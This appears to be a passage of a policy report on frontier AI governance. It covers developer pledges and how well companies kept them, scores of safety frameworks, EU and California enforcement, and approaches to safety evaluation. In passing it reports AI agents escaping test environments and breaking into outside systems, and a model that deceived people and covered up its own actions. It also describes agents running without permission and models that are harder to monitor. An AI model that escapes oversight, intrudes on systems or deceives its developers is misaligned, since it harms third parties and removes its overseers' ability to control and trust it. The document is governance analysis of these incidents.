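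These disagreements depend largely on how much people trust tests and how much they trust officials. Someone who distrusts both could reasonably support either the weakest requirement, disclosure, because officials might abuse licensing powers, or the strongest, a halt, because nobody can show that a model is safe.

### Developers that ask for a law

Some AI companies now support binding rules that would apply to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that the most effective way to slow development until safeguards catch up would be to regulate every frontier developer in the United States. According to Nautilus, he wants the law to require transparency and outside audits and to make embedded evaluators permanent.

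In its own June proposal, *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in weapons defence that no private company can match. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reports in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company favours "reverse federalism", in which Congress builds a national law from recent and pending state laws.

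The two-developer game offers one explanation. Both developers prefer 3 points each to 2, so each gains from a fine that makes the other careful, and neither expects to pay it. A company can therefore sincerely want a law while refusing to slow down alone. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suspects instead that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The details of a company's proposal are better evidence than its speeches of whether it supports regulation out of self-interest. Anthropic's draft bill would cover only very large developers, so most of the costs would fall on Anthropic and its biggest competitors rather than on start-ups. That counts against the suspicion of self-interest. But the draft would also require a court order before the government could block a model, and this would benefit Anthropic too.

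## Whether developers keep their pledges

Developers have kept many of their promises to governments, especially those that required little of them or suited their business. They have also missed deadlines and rewritten some of the most demanding promises. Outsiders can't check whether developers kept many of the rest, because the companies don't publish the evidence.

### What sixteen companies could show

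The most thorough check so far covers the 2023 White House commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues used the pledge's own wording to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

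OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. The next five were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all scored at least 67%. All six companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

Companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what it promised. It does not prove a breach, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company that keeps its weights on machines with no internet connection but tells nobody would score the same as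 one that leaves them on an unguarded server.

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their security secret, but probably not as many as they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators on the security of model weights. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues conclude that other companies could disclose more without helping anyone steal their weights.

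The scores can also overstate what a company has done. The average for watermarks and similar labels was 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared any non-public information with the government.

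A company can deserve a point without the pledge having changed its behaviour. Every company described what its models can do, for example, as any seller would. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, and no company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, a large gap to attribute to two more months under the pledge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the pledge. Measuring the pledge's effect would require comparing signatories with similar companies that never signed.

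### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The Seoul pledge set a deadline of February 2025 for safety frameworks. Sixteen companies signed it at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR. METR also keeps a public list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early, undated edition lists eleven, including a draft from xAI. Eleven is probably close to the number that met the deadline. A later edition adds Nvidia's framework, bringing the total to twelve.

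Ten of the twelve came from the original sixteen signatories. IBM summarised its existing policies without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. METR could list nothing from Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, or from two of the later signatories, 01.AI and Minimax. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), so both had broken their pledges.

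A company can also publish a framework and then ignore it. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although the company had committed in its framework to share them. The model also exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, published in August.

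Both facts come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. The paper scores the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most harm it will accept, such as an amount of money lost to cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons.

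Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The standard is deliberately ambitious, and AI companies have had only a few years to meet it. But most companies could do far better by copying their rivals. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, or 51% according to the paper's abstract.

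Companies scored lowest on how they decide that a risk is too high. None reached 25% for defining the risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe". Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model poses a "severe" biological risk. Its testers find that novices with the model complete twice as many steps towards making a virus as novices without it, but the developer calls this serious rather than severe and does not pause. Nobody can show that it broke its promise, whereas anyone with the test results could if the developer had promised to pause when novices completed 50% more steps.

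### What each grader measures

Four organisations or research teams have now examined developers in some detail, and they did not examine the same thing.

| Who | What they examine | Coverage | Results | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept the White House pledge | 16 companies, to December 2024 | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% | Anything companies do but don't publish |
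| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of safety frameworks | 12 companies, 2025 | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Whether companies follow the wording, and whether it works |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in general, including incidents and lobbying | 9 companies, to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic C+, Mistral F | False or incomplete claims by companies |
| METR | Models and internal evidence | Companies that agree to take part | Written findings, no grades | Companies that decline |

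For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on 37 indicators, and they assigned letter grades. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for the section on safety frameworks, but its own panel assigned the grades and gave Anthropic the highest, a B-.

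These grades don't measure whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promised little can outrank one that broke a promise. Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul pledge and has no framework, but the reviewers gave it a D- for frameworks, partly because it has safety staff. Mistral signed the pledge but published no framework, and it got an F.

The graders' own views and ties to companies are relevant to their scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why a company would fail to write a document it had promised. SaferAI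 discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ranking.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to an audit. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also admits that the need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

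Reviewers with access to a developer's evidence can find problems that someone grading only its policy would miss. Anthropic's framework promises outside reviews of its risk reports, and METR (2026) carried out one of them. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, which relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged that the report did not support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

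### Promises to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the most demanding part of its safety framework. Earlier versions committed the company to pause on its own if it could not control a dangerous model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version commits Anthropic only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do.

The change itself did not clearly break the Seoul pledge, since signatories may revise their approach if they explain the revision publicly. But the Seoul promise to stop at a threshold has no exception for what rivals do. If Anthropic later released a model above its threshold because a rival had released one, it could be following its own framework while breaking the Seoul pledge.

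A reasonable argument for Anthropic's new position is that, as in the two-developer game, a company that is careful alone might lose its customers to a faster rival without making the world any safer. But every developer can make this argument, and none will stop if each waits for the others.

Other developers have also loosened their commitments. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its safeguards if competitors behaved differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had weakened its own. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board". But the trend was partly under way already. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues had found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. They had also found changes for which companies gave no clear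 reason, which are harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge than Anthropic's open change.

Companies are free to revise their pledges, and they have both strengthened and weakened them. Google DeepMind, for instance, extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company, but gave up its pause commitments.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each statement is conditional on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms they can verify. Nobody has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a promise would be hard to break because its conditions may never arise.

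### The incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 do not by themselves show that developers broke their pledges. Companies had promised to test their models and look for such dangers, and a company can test carefully and still have an accident.

The incidents do show a gap in the promises. Under the White House pledge, companies test a model before they release it, but an agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing one of its models only after it had been widely used inside the company. No other developer disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. The companies had reason to worry about the period before release. METR concluded from an exercise that spring that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start to run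 without permission on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down.

Sanger writes that companies discovered almost all of the cases afterwards and that, by their own account, their layers of early warning had failed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades in its 2026 index don't reflect later disclosures.

Slow disclosure probably counts against the pledges more than the accidents themselves do. In one case, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal, and the government was not notified until months later. The companies had promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments but set no deadline, so it is hard to say when a delay became a breach. OpenAI's own rules would not have settled the question either. The company told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of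 a serious incident.

A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't look for stolen data or warn the people affected. A promise to report within, say, 72 hours would at least have set a deadline that everyone could check, as the state laws on critical incidents do.

### Pauses that no regulator ordered

The best evidence for voluntary restraint comes from the same months. OpenAI ended work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model showed high levels of what the company calls deception, including covering up its own actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off", according to Sanger. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training its latest models until it was confident of better safeguards.

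Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the institute also criticises Anthropic's military work and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use.

No regulator ordered any of these decisions, and some of them must have been expensive. They show that developers sometimes hold back products they could sell. It is less clear that pledges were the reason. OpenAI's agents had just embarrassed the company in public, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. A deceptive model could also have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. California's law already penalised large developers that broke their own frameworks, so developers faced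 legal pressure even in the voluntary decisions of 2026.

A better test would be a case in which a company held back a profitable model because the model had crossed a published threshold, at a time when few people were watching. Outsiders would struggle to find such a case, because a company need not announce a model it never planned to release publicly. They would struggle even more to find the opposite case, in which a company's model crossed the threshold and the company told nobody.

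### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer, with mixed results. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to principles and codes on safety and pollution.

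Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, they could compare members with other chemical companies over about a decade. They found no sign that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with poorer records were also more likely to join. King and Lenox attributed these results to the lack of explicit sanctions, which meant a company could enjoy the programme's good name and leave the hard work to others.

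This study tested a pledge's effects better than any study of AI pledges has, because it had a comparison group and a measure of harm that the companies did not choose. It doesn't show that every such programme fails. The chemical association later required members to obtain independent certification, and the 2000 results don't measure how well that worked.

The nuclear industry did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its staff and engineers from other utilities inspect and rate each plant every couple of years. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives hear their plants' ratings in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' fear that one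 more bad accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry.

The institute's power depended partly on the government. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little effect. With the plant closed, it pressed the company's directors over the quality of management, and the top executives left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the following years, but the commission had also tightened its own rules, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

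| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | AI pledges in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Mostly the companies themselves | The institute, with engineers from other utilities | Mostly the companies; outsiders by invitation |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Very little | Criticism before its peers and higher insurance premiums | Bad publicity |
| Can a regulator step in? | Yes, under pollution laws, but not to enforce the programme | Yes, by closing the plant | In some places, under separate laws |
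| Do outsiders have a good measure of results? | Yes, reported emissions | Yes, such as emergency shutdowns | Not yet |

AI pledges resemble the chemical programme more than the nuclear one. Developers could copy parts of the nuclear model without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They could also let engineers from one company inspect another, and make insurance or membership depend on the findings.

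AI developers would find it harder to copy the utilities' relationship with each other. In the 1980s most American utilities had a monopoly in their own region, so a company in Pennsylvania lost no customers by sharing its mistakes with one in California. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and either could gain months by learning what had gone wrong in the other's laboratory.

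## Whether binding rules change what developers do

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show how much they change developers' behaviour. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026. A New York City law on hiring software has been in force longer, and its results are discouraging.

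### What would count as an effect

Companies often have other reasons to do what a law requires. Suppose a law requires large developers to publish a report with each new model. Before the law, five of the ten large developers did so, and a year later eight do. Over the same period, the number rises from four to five among ten smaller developers that the law exempts. One of the three additional large developers might have started publishing without the law, so the law's likely effect is two developers rather than three.

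That estimate assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. If customers had started to demand reports only from large developers, or newspapers had criticised only them, that might explain the difference between the groups even if the law had no effect. Good evidence would be a change that came after the duty began, only among the companies it covers, and that publicity and customers can't explain. Companies may prepare early, so a change shortly before the duty begins could still be due to the law.

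This kind of comparison is difficult for frontier AI because there are few large developers, and most are subject to both European and Californian law. A company that improves its tests to satisfy European regulators will probably use the same tests everywhere, which leaves no unaffected group to compare it with. The timing also makes it hard to separate the possible causes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July 2026, and the Commission's powers to fine developers began on 2 August. A developer that tightened its test environments that autumn may have feared a fine, the embarrassment that OpenAI had just suffered, or both.

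### Europe's requests for information

Most of the leading developers signed the EU's code of practice. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies on the Commission's list. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only part of it.

The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed what developers do, since all five companies had already made similar promises in Seoul. Mistral is the most interesting case because it never published the safety framework it promised there. As a signatory of the code, it would have to send the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk. If it has, the code achieved something the Seoul pledge did not. But the code doesn't require companies to publish their full frameworks, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether Mistral has sent one.

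Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now restrict access to AI models as well as fine their developers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

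One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of the material used to train their models nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. So a year after the duty to publish a summary began, many companies were apparently ignoring it. Some may still have had time to comply, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to meet the requirements for older models.

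These 30 companies could be a better test of enforcement than the famous cases. Few customers or journalists ask for a summary of training data, so publicity is unlikely to make a company publish one. If most of the companies publish summaries within a few months of the requests, the AI Office will probably be the reason, though researchers would still need to find out how many were about to publish anyway.

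The other set concerned safety. The AI Office asked developers how they protect their models, how they use outside experts to test them and how they monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns that they were not so simple. According to Mondaq, a request to the developer of a general-purpose model must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

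On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

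The incident reports are probably the best sign so far that the Act affects what developers do, because developers sent them to an EU authority that can penalize failure to report. But OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed several incidents publicly, so they might have reported to the authority without a legal duty.

The gaps in the reports are partly due to ignorance. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty on its own could reward carelessness. Suppose one developer records everything its agents do and finds forty intrusions, while another keeps few records and finds two. The first has to send forty reports and answer questions about each, though its agents may be no more dangerous. Regulators therefore need to check both how many reports a developer sends and how well it monitors its agents.

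By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines or orders against developers of general-purpose models. Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations could follow. Several European campaign groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also object in their open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used and how its model performed in tests.

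Checking a developer's claim that its model failed to help novices make a virus would take the AI Office considerable work. The office would need the model, the questions, the test records and specialists who could judge whether the answers were useful. It would also need to know whether the developer had tried hard to get useful answers from the model. The Act gives the office the right to obtain much of this, but officials have to exercise that right.

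### California's first year

A month after SB 53 took effect, its author, Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Unlike his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so the state depends mainly on developers' own documents, reports and whistleblowers.

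Developers have published those documents. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025. But most large developers already had safety frameworks because of the Seoul pledge, so the law is not the reason those frameworks exist.

SB 53 might deserve credit for the contents of companies' safety policies if they now made firmer promises or kept them more carefully. But in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, one prominent change went the other way when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Nobody has shown that the law contributed to that decision, and the new policy refers to competitors rather than liability. Still, SB 53 and the law on deceptive practices give developers the same reason to promise less.

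That same month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation of a breach. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had released it without them.

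OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if a model with High hacking ability could also work on its own for long periods. The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The disagreement was more about what OpenAI had promised than about what it had done. A court would have to decide whether a developer may rely on its own reading of a rule it wrote. If so, a vague framework gives the developer considerable protection, but if not, developers will probably write narrower frameworks. New York's new office may be able to avoid part of the problem by demanding clearer wording in advance.

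Nobody outside the state government knows how many critical incidents developers reported in 2026. The law keeps individual reports confidential, and the state's emergency services office doesn't have to produce an anonymised summary until January 2027. The number may be small even if every developer complied, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would count only under another category, such as deception of the developer that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

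In August 2026 OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security. This requirement would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack took place. It would also help with the problem Virkkunen described, because it would make developers look for incidents, which they must do before they can report them.

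### The state sues under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November.

On its cover page, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control and constant oversight. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs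 that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the argument for the nuisance claim, which is that unsafe tests endanger businesses, public bodies and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI could therefore lose on this claim even if every public statement it made was accurate.

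OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of the report.

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might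 matter more than either sum.

The figure of 80 is useful evidence about legal powers because OpenAI gave it to an office that was investigating the company and could issue subpoenas. The figure is OpenAI's own, and International Business Times UK points out that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The investigation also shows the limits of those powers. According to the complaint, OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

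Both laws on the cover page are much older than SB 53, and Bonta could have brought these claims even if SB 53 had never passed. The suit is therefore weak evidence about whether SB 53 works. A breach of SB 53 might still become part of the case, since the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that other laws forbid.

Four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier under the same competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask for court orders rather than money. Their examples include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, a court could order the five developers to make changes that neither the developers' pledges nor SB 53 had brought about.

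### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks applicants for jobs or promotions, in July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The city's law doesn't forbid employers from using software with a ratio of 0.6, but it requires them to publish the ratio.

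*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit results and notices to applicants, searching as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

Wright and colleagues could not show that any of the other employers had broken the law, although those numbers could suggest widespread noncompliance. The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, software does this if its score is the only factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a conclusion that people reached by other means. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that description and doesn't have to publish its reasoning.

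Suppose a department store's software scores 2,000 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 50. If the recruiter follows the scores, the store needs an audit. If she says she gives each applicant's experience as much weight as the score, the store may not need one. An applicant who finds no audit on the store's website can't tell whether the store is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such software. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

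The same discretion may have distorted the results that employers published. Nearly all of them showed ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be fair by this measure, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The published audits can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many audits employers kept private.

The city agency responsible for the law relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work in December 2025 and found that it had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff.

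The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one that had failed to comply. The comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Both were applying the same law, so the difference came largely from how they checked.

It is easier to tell who is covered by the frontier laws than by the hiring law, because a developer's computing power and revenue leave records, while a recruiter's reasons for choosing someone may never be written down. But developers report their own computing power, which is one reason the European campaigners want officials to verify it. A developer that understated it could escape the strictest duties, much as an employer escapes an audit in New York.

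The hiring law was binding, with fines of up to $1,500 for a repeated violation, but most employers could ignore it at little risk, much like a developer that breaks a pledge. The early record in Europe and California is somewhat better, because officials have started to ask questions that companies can't simply decline to answer. But it does not yet include a case in which a legal requirement was the only apparent reason a developer made a model safer.

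## Two views of what a safety evaluation should examine

Pledges and laws both call for developers to evaluate their models, but few specify whether to test a model's capabilities or to study it in use. There are reasonable arguments for both kinds of evaluation, and few people would drop either.

### The case for testing capabilities first

Some harms are so severe that a developer needs to know before release whether its model could cause them. If a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, for example, one user could start an epidemic. The developer also can't recall a model after people have downloaded its weights.

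A study of ordinary users would probably miss this danger. If one user in a million would try to make a virus, a study of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person. Even if it did, no ethics committee would let the researchers wait to see whether the attempt succeeded. Testers don't need to find such a person if they ask the model the dangerous questions themselves.

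*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, credits Shevlane and colleagues with distinguishing two kinds of safety evaluation in 2023. Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could do harm, for example by breaking into computers. Alignment evaluations test whether it tends to do harm, for example by pursuing goals its users did not intend.

Hacking is a good subject for the first kind of test. A tester can build a small imitation of a company's network, cut it off from the internet, give the model a task such as reading a protected file, and count how many of the required steps the model completes. Suppose one model completes 6 of 20 steps and its successor completes 15. Officials would learn that the danger is growing before criminals could use the new model, and they could compare the result with a competitor's model on the same test.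 The British government's AI Security Institute was testing leading companies' models for dangerous capabilities in 2024.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues want companies to test for dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, then test whether the safeguards work. They found that most companies reported only one of these results. If the model that completed 15 steps refuses to start once its safeguards are on, the test with safeguards alone would make it look harmless. The test without them would show the developer that a thief who stole the weights and removed the safeguards would have a capable hacking tool.

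The best argument for capability evaluation is that a convincing negative result applies in every setting. If a model can't help make a virus, it can't help a student, a hospital or a terrorist make one. Studies of use don't generalise nearly as well. A chatbot that did no harm at a hospital in Leeds might still do harm at a clinic in Lucknow.

However, a negative result shows only that the testers failed to get the model to do something, and someone with better tools or more patience might succeed. The argument also applies only to dangerous skills. The hospital's chatbot endangers the man with chest pain because it lacks the skill to recognise a possible heart attack from a poor description, and a less capable model would probably be worse for him.

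### Misinformation at three layers

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm. They consider capability evaluation essential but not enough, and add two more layers, human interaction and systemic impact. Each layer takes in more of the context than the one before. Evaluators can work on all three at once, and the layers aren't ordered by importance.

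The paper uses misinformation as its main example:

| Layer | What evaluators want to know | How they could find out | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model produce false statements or realistic fake pictures? | Check its answers against reference works; have people rate its pictures | Whether anyone would be misled |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the material, and does it change what they think or do? | Run experiments that measure people's beliefs before and after they see it | Whether the effect would spread through society |
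| Systemic impact | Is false material spreading, and do people trust the news less? | Track the amount of synthetic material in circulation and survey public trust | How much of any change is due to AI |

A count of false outputs is a poor measure of misinformation by itself. A fake video of a cat scuba diving is false but will mislead hardly anyone. But when an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter in May 2023, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the American stock market briefly fell. A capability test could have shown that a model made realistic pictures of explosions, but not that newsrooms would repeat the story without checking it.

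Two models can rank differently depending on which layer is evaluated. Suppose model A answers 2% of health questions falsely, but so confidently that users believe 80% of the false answers. Model B answers 5% falsely but shows its sources, so users check them and believe only 20% of the false answers. Model A has the better test score, but it misleads users on 16 of every 1,000 questions, compared with 10 for model B.

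A safeguard can also work as designed and still cause trouble. In 2023, developers promised the White House that they would provide watermarks and similar ways to identify AI-generated material. Evaluators at the capability layer could check that every synthetic picture has a label. But Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labeling some material can make people more likely to believe unlabeled material, which could include fakes from a developer that never signed the pledge. They want researchers to test whether this happens with generative AI, which would require an experiment with people.

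Effects on society are even harder to isolate. One approach is to compare places where people have different access to an AI system. Researchers did this with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, to see whether a chatbot was reducing the amount of knowledge people share in public.

Records of actual harm give some support for studying context. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not chosen to use the system. These people were most often harmed by someone else's malicious, undisclosed or unwelcome use of it, while users were most often harmed by hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. The paper concludes that capability evaluations mostly protect users, and that protecting everyone else also requires evaluating human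 interaction with the system, though even that is probably not enough.

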